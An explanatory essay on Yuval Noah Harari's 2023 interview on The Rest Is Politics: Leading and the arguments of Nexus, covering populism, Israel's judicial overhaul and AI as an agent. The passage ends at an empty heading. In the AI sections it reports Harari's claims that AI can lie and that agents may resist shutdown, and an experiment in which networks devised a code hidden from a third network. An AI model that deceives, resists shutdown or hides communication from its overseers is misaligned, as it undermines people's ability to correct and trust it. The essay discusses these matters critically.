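# Yuval Noah Harari's interview on The Rest Is Politics: Leading, and the ideas of Nexus

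## The interview: when it was released and what it covered

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari gave a two-part interview to *Leading*, a British podcast on which Alastair Campbell, a former political adviser, and Rory Stewart, a former government minister, talk to politicians and other public figures. The first part (episode 29, 54 minutes) came out on 31 July 2023 and deals with the political crisis in Israel. The second (episode 31, 59 minutes) came out on 14 August and deals with artificial intelligence, history and the future of humankind. Harari later covered much of the same ground at length in *Nexus*, a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI, which came out on 10 September 2024.

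Paying subscribers to the podcast could hear the second part from 31 July 2023. According to the show notes to part 1, in Leading (2023), everyone else would get it "next Monday". The episode list in the encyclopedia article *Leading (podcast)* shows that the podcast released an interview with the boxer Anthony Joshua that Monday instead, and Harari's second part a week later. Harari must therefore have finished the interview by the end of July, so nothing in part 2 responds to the events of August.

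### The guest and the hosts

Harari is a medieval and military historian who became famous for *Sapiens*, a history of humankind. It had sold 25 million copies by January 2024, according to his publisher's announcement, Penguin Random House's *Random House Unveils NEXUS* (2024). Its successor, *Homo Deus*, is about the future. Part 2 of the interview covers roughly the same span as those two books, from what separates humans from other animals to machines. In part 1, Harari spoke more as a citizen, about protests he had seen himself.

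Campbell ran communications for Tony Blair, the Labour prime minister. Labour expelled him in 2019 after he voted for the Liberal Democrats in that year's European elections. Stewart, a former diplomat, served in Theresa May's Conservative government as prisons minister and then as international development secretary. He lost his place in the parliamentary party in 2019 for rebelling against Boris Johnson's approach to Brexit, and later gave up his party membership. He therefore had a personal stake in the interview's discussion of what had happened to conservative parties. His memoir, published a month after part 2, criticises Johnson and argues that political standards in Britain have declined.

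The two men launched their main show, *The Rest Is Politics*, in March 2022, with the motto "disagree agreeably". In January 2023, the production company Goalhanger added *Leading*, now titled *The Rest Is Politics: Leading*, so that they could interview people every week, including people from outside politics. New episodes usually appear on Mondays.

Campbell has called Harari "a very clever man" in print, and the publisher's page for Harari's *Nexus* quotes Stewart among its praise for the book: "One of the most remarkable intellects of our generation". Stewart and Harari met again in a three-way conversation with the Filipino-American journalist Maria Ressa, which The Guardian published in October 2025. The interview is still useful as a source for Harari's views, and a friendly host may draw a guest out further than a hostile one, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a rigorous test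 of his argument. Campbell's own account of the interview mentions no point on which he or Stewart disagreed with Harari.

### Part 1: the crisis in Israel

The first part of the interview is titled *Crisis and tragedy in Israel* in Goalhanger's listing on a public audio platform, *Yuval Noah Harari*. The notes open with the quotation "We are facing spiritual and moral destruction", followed by the question of whether Israeli democracy is in the most dangerous moment of its history. Harari appeared on the podcast to describe the protests against Benjamin Netanyahu's government. Netanyahu had led a far-right coalition to victory in November 2022, and in July 2023 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, voted for his plan to limit the power of the country's highest court. A podcast from American University covers these events in more detail.

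The quotation is unattributed in the notes, but the idea is recognisably Harari's. In *Yuval Noah Harari*, a separate Jewish News interview about the same government, he called the moment the biggest spiritual crisis Judaism had faced for generations. He said Judaism was used to physical dangers, but this time the threat was "spiritual destruction". He added that the government's actions were splitting Israeli society and Jewish communities around the world. If he meant the same thing on *Leading*, he was describing a change in what Israel and Judaism stood for, not predicting a military defeat.

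Campbell described the mood of the July interview in a column that October for The New European, a British weekly. He wrote that Harari had been growing "ever more radicalised" amid the protests, and that he plainly loved his country and hated what its government was doing to it. The three men also regretted that they saw so little will, in Israel or elsewhere, to revive the Middle East peace process. Netanyahu had brought into his cabinet people who, in Campbell's words, thought peaceful co-existence "neither possible nor desirable". A two-state solution and large-scale violence both seemed remote at the time. Campbell remembered "a fairly normal interview" about one more country going through a bad patch, but he was writing after the Hamas attack of 7 October, which would have made almost anything from July seem normal by comparison.

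### Part 2: humans, AI and the conservative parties

Campbell (2023) posted notes for the second part, *The dangers of AI and the future of humanity*, on his website in *Yuval Noah Harari*. They consist of little more than three questions: what makes *Homo sapiens* unique among living creatures, what will happen to society if artificial intelligence dictates culture, and why conservative parties across the world have "committed suicide".

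The notes don't include Harari's answer to the first of these, but he has given much the same answer for years, and the rest of his argument depends on it. Introducing *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (2026), the journalist Ezra Klein remarked that Harari's bestsellers have one major topic, cooperation. One person is no match for a lion, but very large numbers of people working together can build cities and empires, and no other mammal does anything similar. The puzzle is how so many people manage to cooperate.

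People in small groups can cooperate because they know one another and remember who shares food and who cheats. In *Sapiens*, Harari puts the natural limit of a group that relies on this personal knowledge at about 150 members. In larger groups, most members are strangers and need another reason to expect decent behaviour from one another. Harari proposes that they have one because they all believe the same story. Two Catholics who have never met can pool their money to build a hospital because both accept the same account of God and what God wants, and two citizens can fight side by side because both believe in the nation.

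A *shared story* is a belief that lets large numbers of strangers cooperate because they all hold it, such as belief in a nation, a god or money. Harari uses the word "story" to mean that such things, unlike a mountain, exist only as long as people believe in them, not that they are lies. A banknote is nearly useless as paper, and it buys bread only as long as the baker expects the miller to accept it in turn. One customer who loses faith in money changes nothing, but if everybody lost faith at once, the notes would be worthless. Companies, borders and constitutions also depend on shared belief, and they have real effects on people's lives.

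In GZERO Media's *Why the world isn't fair*, a conversation recorded in front of a New York audience in early 2024, Harari argued that the ability to invent and believe shared stories made societies, governments and laws possible, but also led to wars, inequality and exploitation. "Humans don't fight over territory and food," he told his interviewer, the political scientist Ian Bremmer. That is too sweeping as history, because people have fought over both, but it shows how much weight he puts on belief. He gave this account of human uniqueness both before and after the *Leading* interview, so he probably gave Campbell and Stewart the same one.

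On this view, the question about AI and culture follows from the one about human uniqueness. Shared stories hold societies together, so it matters a great deal who or what composes them, and until recently only people could. The International Monetary Fund's podcast *Yuval Noah Harari on Human Evolution and the AI Revolution* frames his concern as what happens "when humans no longer hold the pen". The fullest text of Harari's arguments from the weeks around the interview is the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yuval Noah Harari*, which records a long conversation released two weeks before part 1. It opens with Harari imagining people shut inside a "world of illusions created by an alien intelligence" that they do not understand, although it understands them. He called this "a kind of spiritual enslavement". The transcript is a good guide to his thinking in July 2023, though he may have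 put his argument quite differently to Campbell and Stewart.

An outside account of Harari's answer exists only for the third question. In a short post about the episode, *Yuval Noah Harari on the post-truth revolutionary right*, the listener Doug Belshaw picked out a passage five to ten minutes in. He reports Harari saying that the old division between left and right had stopped making sense, because the right had largely given up its role as guardian of tradition and left the other side in the awkward position of protecting it. Belshaw's post is brief and informal, and it dates the recording of part 1 to August, which the release date rules out. But his summary closely matches the question in the show notes, and he had no obvious reason to invent it.

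Goalhanger does not appear to have published a transcript of either part, so anyone who wants Harari's exact words has to listen to the audio. The show's own page for part 1, on The Rest Is Politics website, has the same notes as the public platforms. The written sources are two sets of show notes, Belshaw's post, and Campbell's column. These establish the subjects of the conversation and the outline of one argument, about the political right, but include none of Harari's wording on AI.

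### Campbell's column and the October interview

Campbell's column is the only account by someone who was in the conversation. He lists its themes as populism, polarisation and "post-truth", along with the fears that he, Stewart and Harari shared about where all three were heading. He names the populist leaders they discussed, including Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin, Viktor Orbán and Boris Johnson. The column doesn't mention AI, even though the title of part 2 is about it. Campbell was writing for a political paper in the second week of a war, so the omission reflects the occasion more than how much of the two episodes was about AI.

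He also wrote that the two episodes were "among the most listened to on record", but he gave no figures, and as a co-host he is not a neutral judge of the show's success. Still, he and Stewart wanted Harari back within weeks.

That second invitation led to a separate interview, which people can easily confuse with the first. It came out on 13 October 2023 as episode 181 of the main show, six days after Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group that controlled Gaza, attacked Israel. The notes for *Israel, invasion, and the trap laid by Hamas* (Campbell, 2023) cover only the war, including the possibility that Hamas wanted Israel to invade Gaza, the danger that the crisis would strengthen Israel's ultra-nationalist right, and how other countries should respond.

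Most of the written record of what Harari said in that conversation comes from the same column. He had relatives who survived the attack on one of the kibbutzim, the communal villages where Hamas killed many of the residents. He said Israelis and Palestinians could barely find "a millimetre" of emotional space for any pain except their own. Campbell was impressed that Harari still maintained that nobody should equate all Palestinians with Hamas, that a democracy must not fight the way terrorists do, and that a people can be victim and perpetrator at the same time. Harari also delivered the speech he thought Netanyahu ought to give, in which the prime minister would accept responsibility, promise to see the crisis through and then leave office. Campbell admired its logic but thought Netanyahu would almost certainly never give it.

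In a passage of the column that touches on the wider argument, Campbell writes that populist leaders have wreaked havoc on the "besmirched liberal order" (the quotation marks are his), and that without order what remains is disorder. He presents this as perhaps Harari's most powerful point. But it may come from either the summer or the October interview, since Campbell has just said that populist leaders came up "in both interviews". Some of the phrasing is probably Campbell's, because he moves between Harari's views and his own without marking the change.

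### *Nexus*, a year later

Penguin Random House announced *Nexus* on 24 January 2024, almost six months after part 1 of the interview, and published it that September. Between the interview and the book, Harari took up a research fellowship at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies dangers that could end or cripple human civilisation. The centre announced the appointment in *Disruption, Democracy & the Global Order* (2024), its report of a talk he gave. In the talk, he argued that avoiding a world war should come first, since peace would supply the resources and wisdom for dealing with the other risks.

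The *Leading* interview was not part of the launch of *Nexus*, and Harari did not return to the show to promote the book. He does not appear in the show's 2024 episode list, which runs from 1 January to 30 December. On 9 September, the day before *Nexus* came out, the guest was Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, who discussed how to fight fake news and strengthen democracy. Harari spoke in London on 9 and 10 October, at events advertised on How To Academy's page *Yuval Noah Harari*, while *Leading* was running a two-part interview with the Labour politician Alan Johnson.

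Harari does not seem to have returned to the programme since. He does not appear in Goalhanger's *The Rest Is Politics: Leading* feed up to the end of May 2026, or on the *Leading* page of Alastair Campbell's website from June to mid-November, although that page skips episode 197, from mid-July. The programme continued to cover AI with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who appeared two weeks after Harari's second part and again in September 2026. The notes for the September episode on Campbell's website included the question of whether AI models should have legal personhood.

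In its announcement, Penguin Random House described *Nexus* as a study of how the flow of information has made and unmade human societies, with examples including the Bible, the early modern witch-hunts, Stalinism, Nazism and present-day populism. Harari said in the same announcement that history is not deterministic and that the book does not claim to predict the future. He wanted to show that people can still prevent the worst outcomes by making informed choices.

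## How information holds societies together, and how populism weakens democracy

In the prologue to *Nexus*, Harari argues that people misuse power mainly because of how they cooperate, and much less because of greed or cruelty. He points out that most Germans in 1933 were not psychopaths, yet a great many voted for Hitler. In his account, large networks of cooperation make humankind powerful, but the way people build these networks inclines them to use that power badly. He traces the fault to information, since even wise and kind people are likely to make bad decisions when they have bad information. He uses *information network* to mean people, documents and now machines, linked by the information that passes between them.

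A shared story makes it easy to add people to a network. If 150 people all had to know one another, they would need 11,175 relationships. If they only had to know the same story, they would need 150 links, and each new member would add one more. The story does not have to be true for this to work. Harari writes that most information serves to "create new realities by tying together disparate things" rather than to describe reality.

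One of Harari's examples is Cher Ami, a carrier pigeon widely credited with saving an American battalion from its own side's shells in the First World War. The historian Frank Blazich found in 2021 that headquarters had learned the battalion's position about twenty minutes before the pigeon arrived, and that there is no proof the pigeon was Cher Ami. The preserved bird nevertheless drew patriots and veterans to the Smithsonian, and even survivors of the battalion came to accept the legend.

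### The naive view and the witch hunts

The *naive view of information* is Harari's name for the belief that more information leads to more truth, and so to wisdom and better use of power. People who hold it accept that lies can win for a while, but expect honest networks to beat deluded ones in the long run. Few would put it so bluntly, but some have held it. In a comment printed at the front of the paperback, Bill Gates counts himself among those who saw more information as always a good thing, and concedes that Harari is right.

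On The Jordan Harbinger Show, an American podcast, Harari said that if people just flood the world with information, the truth "sinks to the bottom". He explained that a true account of an epidemic requires research, which takes time and money, while anyone can make up a false one on the spot. The true account will also be complicated, and parts of it may be painful to hear, whereas a made-up one can be as simple and flattering as the audience likes.

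Harari's argument leaves out the harm that false beliefs can do to the people who hold them. A farmer who trusts a bad almanac loses the harvest and has a reason to look for a better almanac. The argument is much stronger when believers don't suffer for their mistakes, as in the European witch hunts, where the believers had other people burned.

Copernicus's 1543 book on the motions of the heavens sold far fewer copies than *The Hammer of Witches*, a witch-hunting manual from the 1480s, according to Wink's notes on *Nexus*, *Information has no essential link to truth* (2025). Harari contrasts these sales with the many accounts that credit the printing press for the scientific revolution. The manual's author, Heinrich Kramer, was a Dominican friar and inquisitor. In 1485 he tried to prosecute a group of women in Innsbruck for witchcraft, but the bishop had the suspects freed and told him to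 leave, and Kramer then made his case in print.

People had long believed in harmful magic, but for most of the Middle Ages the authorities had been fairly tolerant of suspected witches. Kramer described a conspiracy of witches in league with the devil. He told secular magistrates they had a duty to hunt it down, and he endorsed the use of torture and hearsay to do so. Printers issued fourteen editions of his manual by 1520 and fifteen more between 1574 and 1620. Between 1450 and 1750, European authorities prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

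The witch hunts reinforced the error behind them. Under torture, suspects confessed and named accomplices. The confessions seemed to confirm the theory, and the names led to more arrests and more confessions. The files grew, but Harari asks whether "the entire silo of witch-hunting data" contained any truth.

The historical evidence supports the example, although print was only one cause among several. In Central European cities, the odds of a first witch trial were about 30 per cent higher after a decade with nearly three new editions of the manual than after a decade with one. Trials in nearby towns and close trade ties to other well-connected cities also raised the odds. Theologians had begun to work out the new theory of witchcraft before it was printed. Printing then spread it beyond the reach of people like the bishop, who had been able to stop Kramer in person.

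Pairing Copernicus with Kramer is typical of how Harari writes history, and other historians have objected to the method. In his review for The Atlantic, *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision* (2024), Daniel Immerwahr writes that Harari "boils all of history down to bullet points". Ferguson (2025), in *The Doom Nexus*, accuses him of "shallow scholarship". According to Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (2022), Steven Gunn, who supervised Harari's doctoral thesis, said that in *Sapiens* Harari "leapfrogged" expert criticism by asking questions so large that nobody is an expert on them.

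In *Unstoppable Us*, a Next Big Idea Club interview from before *Nexus*, Harari defends his approach by saying that nobody can write the history of the world in 400 pages without skipping and simplifying. He sees himself as a bridge between specialists and the public. That is a fair answer for a survey like *Sapiens*, but *Nexus* uses history as evidence for a general claim about information. The witch hunts are a clear counterexample, which is enough to refute the idea that more information always brings more truth, but not to show that fiction usually wins.

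### Truth against order

A network that got everything wrong would not last either. Harari explained why to the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, in a conversation transcribed in The Singju Post's *We Can Split The Atom But Not Distinguish Truth*. A bomb whose designers ignore the facts of physics will not explode. But the physicists also need miners, builders and farmers, who are not motivated by E = mc². Millions of people work on such a project because they believe a story about a nation, a faith or a revolution. Harari concludes that the people who know how to tell that story usually give orders to the physicists.

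Large societies need both truth and order, and the two often conflict. An honest account of a nation's past may weaken the loyalty that holds the nation together, so rulers who want order have a motive to suppress it. Such suppression may succeed for a long time. Harari describes Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union as two of the strongest networks in history, despite the delusions at their core. He doesn't think Germany's defeat and the Soviet Union's collapse vindicate the naive view, because he argues that the Axis powers came close to victory in 1941 and 1942, and that Stalin's heirs had a reasonable chance of winning the Cold War.

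In the May 2026 interview, Klein asked whether a society could have too much truth, and Harari agreed that it could. He said an absolute commitment to truth is "a spiritual practice" but a very difficult political programme. He then distinguished fiction from lying. Liars know they are saying something false, but a society can live by a fiction honestly if its members admit that they made it up. The US Constitution, for example, acknowledges its human authors by opening with "We the people", and it includes a procedure for amending it. The Ten Commandments open with God speaking and have no such procedure, even though the tenth takes slavery for granted.

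Slavery is an awkward example for Harari because a society can have the means to correct an error and still leave it uncorrected for generations. The United States had a procedure for amending its constitution from the start, but it abolished slavery only in 1865, after the Union had won the Civil War.

### Networks that can correct themselves

A *self-correcting mechanism* is a way for an institution to find and fix its own errors, such as elections, courts, a free press or scientific review. Harari told Klein that he considers it the most important thing in any large human system. Every large society relies partly on fiction, so he judges a society by whether someone inside it can point out a mistake and get it changed, rather than by whether it has got rid of fiction.

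Science is one of Harari's models, because its institutions reward people for doubting accepted ideas. Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a hostile review of *Nexus*, objects that a faculty of moral philosophers also rewards doubt and new ideas, yet doesn't make the kind of progress biologists do. This dismisses philosophy too quickly, but it exposes a gap in the model. Criticism among colleagues works best when something outside the group, such as an experiment, can prove the whole group wrong. Politics rarely offers such a clear test. An election shows that voters are unhappy with a government, but not which of its policies failed.

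In Harari's account, the difference between democracy and dictatorship "lies in how they handle information", as Duncan puts it in *Pulling Back the Silicon Curtain*. In a dictatorship, information flows to one centre, and nobody can overrule its decisions. A democracy has many centres, including courts, parties, newspapers, universities and local councils, which can make their own decisions and contradict one another in public. If a democratic government hides its losses in a war, a newspaper can publish them, a court can protect the newspaper, and voters can dismiss the government. In a dictatorship, each of these steps would need the permission of the government that hid the losses.

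Harari accepts that democracies make mistakes. He gave Klein the American war in Vietnam and Putin's invasion of Ukraine as examples of leaders overestimating their strength. The difference is that Americans could vote for somebody else. Even so, American combat troops stayed in Vietnam from 1965 to 1973, through two presidential elections.

Elections alone are not enough for democracy, because a government can rig them. Harari told Sorkin that this had just happened in Venezuela. Voters lend a leader great power for a limited time, and the leader may use it to make removal impossible. Harari says the best description of this came from the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who compared democracy to a tram that you ride until you reach your stop. *Nexus* therefore defines democracy as "a distributed information network with strong self-correcting mechanisms", and distinguishes it from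 the dictatorship of a majority.

Harari also says that no large-scale democracy existed before modern information technology, because millions of people could not hold a conversation. Reason's review disputes this, citing the Roman Republic. Julius Caesar's reports from Gaul quickly reached Rome, where audiences probably heard them read aloud, and they kept him popular enough to ease his way to dictatorship. On this reading, the republic fell partly because information travelled well. That weakens Harari's technological explanation of Roman politics, but it does less damage to his point about correction, because most people in Rome had little means of checking Caesar's reports.

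### The "suicide" of the conservative parties

These institutions need looking after, and Harari thinks conservative parties used to do much of that work. But in the second *Leading* episode he said the right had stopped guarding tradition in order, in Belshaw's summary, to "weaponise 'truth'". *Information & Social Order* (Harris, 2024) also lists "the suicide of conservatism" among the topics of an interview about *Nexus*, straight after the conflicts between truth and power and between truth and order.

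Harari argues in *Nexus* that progressives and conservatives used to disagree mostly about the pace of change. Progressives wanted to replace institutions they thought unjust. Conservatives, in the tradition of the eighteenth-century writer Edmund Burke, answered that societies are more complicated than reformers realise and that old institutions hold a lot of experience. In the 2010s and early 2020s, leaders such as Donald Trump took over conservative parties and turned them against civil servants, scientists and even the conduct of elections, which left progressive parties defending the established order. Harari doesn't claim to know the cause, but he suggests that change may have become too fast for a programme of slow change to seem realistic.

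The political scientist Daniel Ziblatt had already argued from history that democracy depends on the right, in *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy* (2017). British Conservatives built a strong party organisation in the nineteenth century and found that they could win mass elections, so they came to accept a wider vote. German conservatives had a much weaker organisation. In 1928 the press owner Alfred Hugenberg, a radical nationalist, took over their main party, and in 1933 he joined Hitler's first cabinet.

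But Ziblatt's explanation differs from Harari's. In his account, British Conservatives accepted democracy because they expected to win under it and could keep their extremists in check, more than out of reverence for tradition. Many conservatives had opposed wider voting rights. If Ziblatt is right, "suicide" is a misleading word for parties that still win elections. It would be more accurate to say that their established leaders lost control of them, as Hugenberg's predecessors did.

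### How populism removes the mechanisms

Harari uses "populism" to mean politics that claims to speak for the one true people and treats courts, media and science as mere tools of power. If the people have a single will and the leader knows it, then anyone who opposes the leader is outside the people, and any election the leader loses must be fraudulent. If everybody is only after power, then a court ruling or a scientific finding is just a move by the other side, and people need only ask whose privileges it serves, not whether it is true.

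This cynical view is almost the reverse of the naive view. Penguin's description of *Nexus* places the book between the two, with information as neither "the raw material of truth" nor "a mere weapon". Harari doesn't think the cynicism belongs only to the right. He told Sorkin that Trump and Karl Marx could shake hands on it. He argues that most people, when they look at themselves, find that they want some power but also want to know the truth, so they should assume the same of others. That counts against the claim that judges care only about power, but it doesn't show that any particular court deserves trust. Harari's answer to corruption is to have many different institutions that can expose one another.

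On this account, an elected populist can dismantle the system piece by piece. Courts are often the first obstacle, because they can declare the leader's measures illegal, so the government changes who appoints the judges or what they may review. Journalists then have less protection against hostile regulators and lawsuits. With a weaker press, voters hear less about the government's failures, and universities and statistical offices that publish unwelcome findings have fewer allies. Elections may continue, but the opposition struggles to reach voters and has no neutral court to hear its complaints. Harari writes in *Nexus*, as quoted in Bajaj's reading notes, that populism begins by warning that all elites are hungry for power, but "often ends by entrusting all power to a single ambitious human".

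Populist governments are more likely than other elected governments to weaken democracy, but most do not, and those that do can still lose elections. In *The Populist Harm to Democracy* (2018), Jordan Kyle and Yascha Mounk found that 23 per cent of populist governments since 1990 had caused significant democratic decline, against 6 per cent of other elected governments. In Poland, the Law and Justice party spent eight years bringing the constitutional court and public broadcasting under its influence, then lost its majority in the election of October 2023.

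Defenders of populism reply that it is a form of correction. If the main parties, the courts and the press all agree on something that much of the public rejects, voting for an outsider may be the only way left to object. Harari accepts part of this. He told Klein that liberals had looked after two of the French Revolution's ideals, liberty and equality, but tended to forget the third, fraternity, by which he means the national community. He said this "proved to be untenable". He thinks of nationalism as caring about strangers enough to pay taxes for their health care, and he doesn't think it has to include hatred of foreigners.

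Harari can therefore grant that voters had good reasons to protest. He objects to political corrections that prevent people from correcting later mistakes. A government can cut immigration, for instance, and still leave courts and broadcasters free to expose its errors.

### The Israeli judicial overhaul

This rule is hard to apply to the crisis behind the first *Leading* episode, because both sides said they were correcting an error. Israel has no single written constitution, only a set of Basic Laws, most of which an ordinary majority can change. The government normally controls the single-chamber parliament. The Supreme Court is therefore the main check on the government between elections.

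In January 2023 the justice minister, Yariv Levin, proposed to give the governing coalition control over the appointment of judges. His plan would also have allowed 61 of the Knesset's 120 members to override the court when it struck down a law, stopped judges from cancelling government decisions as "unreasonable", and weakened the legal advisers in the ministries. Netanyahu suspended the plan in March after mass protests and a general strike. On 24 July the Knesset passed the part about reasonableness by 64 votes to 0, with the opposition boycotting.

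Supporters of the overhaul could fairly ask, on Harari's own terms, who could correct the court. Since the 1990s it had claimed the power to strike down laws, though no statute plainly gave it that power. Three of its judges also sat on the nine-member appointments committee, where a Supreme Court candidate needed seven votes, so together they could block any successor they disliked. But Levin's remedy would have given the power to correct the court to the majority that the court was supposed to check, with no new body to restrain it.

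On 1 January 2024 the court struck down the reasonableness law by eight votes to seven. Twelve of the fifteen judges also held that the court could review Basic Laws in extreme cases. The government complied, so the mechanism worked, but only narrowly. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates the world's political systems, still moved Israel out of its "liberal democracy" category for 2023, for the first time in over fifty years. It cited the government's attacks on the judiciary among its reasons.

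The coalition then tried again to change the appointments committee. In March 2025 the Knesset passed a law that replaces the bar association's two representatives with two lawyers, one picked by the coalition and one by the opposition, and removes the judges' power to block Supreme Court appointments. The law is milder than Levin's original plan because it doesn't give the coalition a majority on the committee. It was to take effect only after the next general election, due by the end of October 2026.

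In the May 2026 interview, Harari criticised Netanyahu on nationalist grounds. He told Klein that nobody in Israel's history had done more to divide the nation, and that in this sense Netanyahu had been "the worst enemy of Israeli nationalism".

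## Why Harari calls AI an agent and not a tool

Harari writes in the prologue to *Nexus* that AI is the first technology that can "make decisions and create new ideas by itself". He concludes that it "isn't a tool – it's an agent". He thinks every earlier technology copied or carried human ideas and decisions, and gave more power to the people behind them. Knives and bombs do not pick their victims, and gramophones cannot compose. The printing press spread Heinrich Kramer's witch-hunting manual, but Kramer supplied the ideas, printers decided that the book would sell, and magistrates decided to act on it.

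Harari uses *agent* to mean something that can make decisions and produce new ideas by itself, whereas a person has to direct a tool. Computer scientists often use the word more loosely, for anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, which would include a thermostat. Philosophers tend to require more, such as the ability to act for reasons. Harari's meaning falls between the two and depends heavily on learning.

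Harari gave his clearest example on The Rich Roll Podcast, in *Our AI Future Is Way Worse Than You Think* (2024). He said a coffee machine that makes coffee in a pre-programmed way is only automatic, even if it is labelled an AI. It becomes an AI if it has watched a customer for weeks, predicts that she wants an espresso, and makes one before she presses a button. It is "really an AI" if it then offers her a drink it has invented, which he called "Bestpresso".

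This distinction separates automation from AI, but it sets a low bar for agency, since a spam filter also learns from experience and acts without asking. Harari adds that nobody can predict how a system that learns will develop, but unpredictability doesn't make something an agent, as a roulette wheel shows. It matters more how much a system can do before a person notices and can undo it, which for a coffee machine is very little.

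Harari's claim about new ideas also needs qualifying. One of his examples is an experiment at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. Two neural networks exchanged messages while a third tried to read them, and after about 15,000 exchanges the pair had a code that the third could not break. The engineers had designed the contest and its scoring, but they had not taught the networks any encryption. The networks found their own method of reaching a goal that people had set, which is less than independent invention but more than a gramophone or microscope could do.

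### Alien intelligence

In July 2023, around the time of the *Leading* episodes, Harari put more weight on how strange AI is. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the letters should stand for "alien intelligence", because AI solves problems and attains goals very differently from humans. He said that people learned to live with industry only after failed experiments such as imperialism and Nazism, and that similar failures with AI could kill hundreds of millions of people. That September he said that people would be terrified to hear that an alien species was on its way to take control of the world, even if it might cure cancer, and that the difference with AI was that the threat was "coming from California" (Fortune, 2023).

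*Nexus* presents AI as a new kind of thing, whereas the comparison with industry treats it as one more dangerous technology. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a Noema magazine interview about the book, Harari combined the two ideas and called AI "an alien agent". He told Roll that "artificial" suggests an artefact under human control, whereas developers release systems that keep learning and changing. AI also does not need sleep. Wall Street traditionally trades from 9:30 to 4:00 on weekdays, and Harari wonders whether people will have to adapt to systems that never stop.

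In Harari's view, AI can be an agent without feeling anything. He defines *intelligence* as the ability to solve problems and attain goals, and *consciousness* as the ability to feel things like pain, pleasure, love and hate. People confuse the two because they go together in humans and other animals. A chess computer, for example, doesn't feel happy when it wins. Harari told Fridman that he doubted computers were conscious, but that nobody yet knew whether consciousness needs a carbon-based body.

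The distinction answers readers who think that a thing without feelings cannot decide anything. Harari points out, in passages of *Nexus* collected in Bajaj's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, that bacteria and plants pursue complex strategies with no apparent awareness, and that human brains "decide" to produce adrenaline without anybody knowing. The reply works, but it makes the claim that AI makes decisions much less startling, because if releasing adrenaline is a decision, then a decision is just the selection of one response over another.

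By January 2026, when he spoke to political and business leaders at Davos, Harari had made AI's agency central to his argument. A person decides whether to use a knife on a salad or on another person, he said, but AI is "a knife that can decide by itself" (transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He added that AI can lie, and that AI agents can acquire "the will to survive", although there was still "zero evidence" that they feel anything. "Will" is a stronger word than he needs, because a system may resist being switched off only because it could not then finish its task, without any wish to live.

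Harari's reply to people who call AI a glorified autocomplete also fits poorly with the word "alien". He said that human thinking may also consist largely of one word following another. If so, AI is rather like us in its use of language, the area he worries about most, as we would expect of systems that learned from human writing.

He then asked the leaders whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, able to own property and go to court. The law already treats corporations this way, along with some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India, but human executives or trustees make the decisions on their behalf. Legal personhood is a harmless fiction for a river, but it would give an AI real powers because the AI could manage its own bank account and file its own lawsuits. This is the most practical consequence of the difference between an agent and a tool.

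### Facebook in Myanmar

Harari's main evidence that algorithms already act as agents is Facebook's part in the persecution of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. The worst violence came in 2016 and 2017. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled after the security forces began a campaign of murder, rape and burning in August 2017, according to Amnesty International UK.

For most people in Myanmar, Facebook was the internet. The company gave its algorithms the goal of increasing user engagement, which meant getting people to spend more time on the platform, where they see more advertisements. Such an algorithm predicts which posts will hold a user's attention, puts them at the top of the feed, and adjusts its predictions based on what the user does next. People in Myanmar were posting cooking lessons and Buddhist sermons on compassion as well as conspiracy theories about the Rohingya.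 Posts that provoked outrage held attention better, so the algorithm showed them to more people.

Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook's Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar* reprints a passage of *Nexus* in which Harari says that the algorithms made decisions. He contrasts Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk, with the abbot Vithuddha, who protected Muslims in his monastery and told a mob that it would have to kill him too. Harari writes that in the contest for attention between such men "the algorithms were the kingmakers", and that they "decided to spread hate-filled conspiracy theories". Elsewhere in the book he compares the algorithms to the churchmen who chose the books of the New Testament, who wrote none of the texts but influenced Christianity more than many of the writers did.

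The word "decided" is partly fair. Nobody at Facebook picked the posts, and by Harari's account nobody at headquarters could even read them. No engineer wrote a rule favouring hatred. But the algorithm did not weigh a sermon against a conspiracy theory as an editor would, because it had only its predictions of engagement to go on and could not give up the goal of increasing engagement. Harari expects this objection and answers that soldiers have a genetic code and follow orders, yet can still make independent decisions. The analogy fails because a soldier can understand an order to burn a village and refuse it. The algorithm made a selection that no human made, but this counts as a decision only in a weak sense that would also apply to adrenaline.

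Some of Harari's figures are evidence of human decisions more than algorithmic ones. In 2015, six of the ten most popular websites on Facebook in Myanmar belonged to legitimate media. By 2017 only two did, and by 2018 none did. Between 2015 and 2018, Facebook launched Instant Articles, a programme that paid publishers according to clicks and views. Executives designed those payments, and publishers responded to them with fake news. Harari also cites an estimate that 53 per cent of the videos people watched in Myanmar had played automatically. Somebody at the company decided to have autoplay, although the algorithm selected the videos.

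The hatred also spread through other channels. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) has a section on how Myanmar's military and authorities actively spread anti-Rohingya content. Kissane, in *Meta in Myanmar, Part II*, adds speeches by officers, Buddhist temples, YouTube videos and anonymous Bluetooth messages in cafes, though none of these had Facebook's reach. Harari accepts that the hatred was much older than Facebook, and he told Roll that he did not want to absolve the humans. There is good evidence that Facebook's algorithms amplified the hatred, but it cannot show how much of the violence would have happened without them.

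For Harari the episode is an example of the *alignment problem*, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what people want when the goal they give it captures only part of that. He sees the same problem in the career of Napoleon, who kept winning battles but, by breaking up the old order in Germany and Italy, helped to create two powerful neighbours that ended France's dominance. The comparison fits Facebook less well than Harari suggests. Facebook wanted engagement and got it. Amnesty International UK reports that Meta, Facebook's parent company, knew that the algorithms were spreading anti-Rohingya content and failed to act. So for much of the time the algorithm was doing roughly what the company had asked, and the conflict was between the company and the people its product harmed.

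### AI agents in 2026

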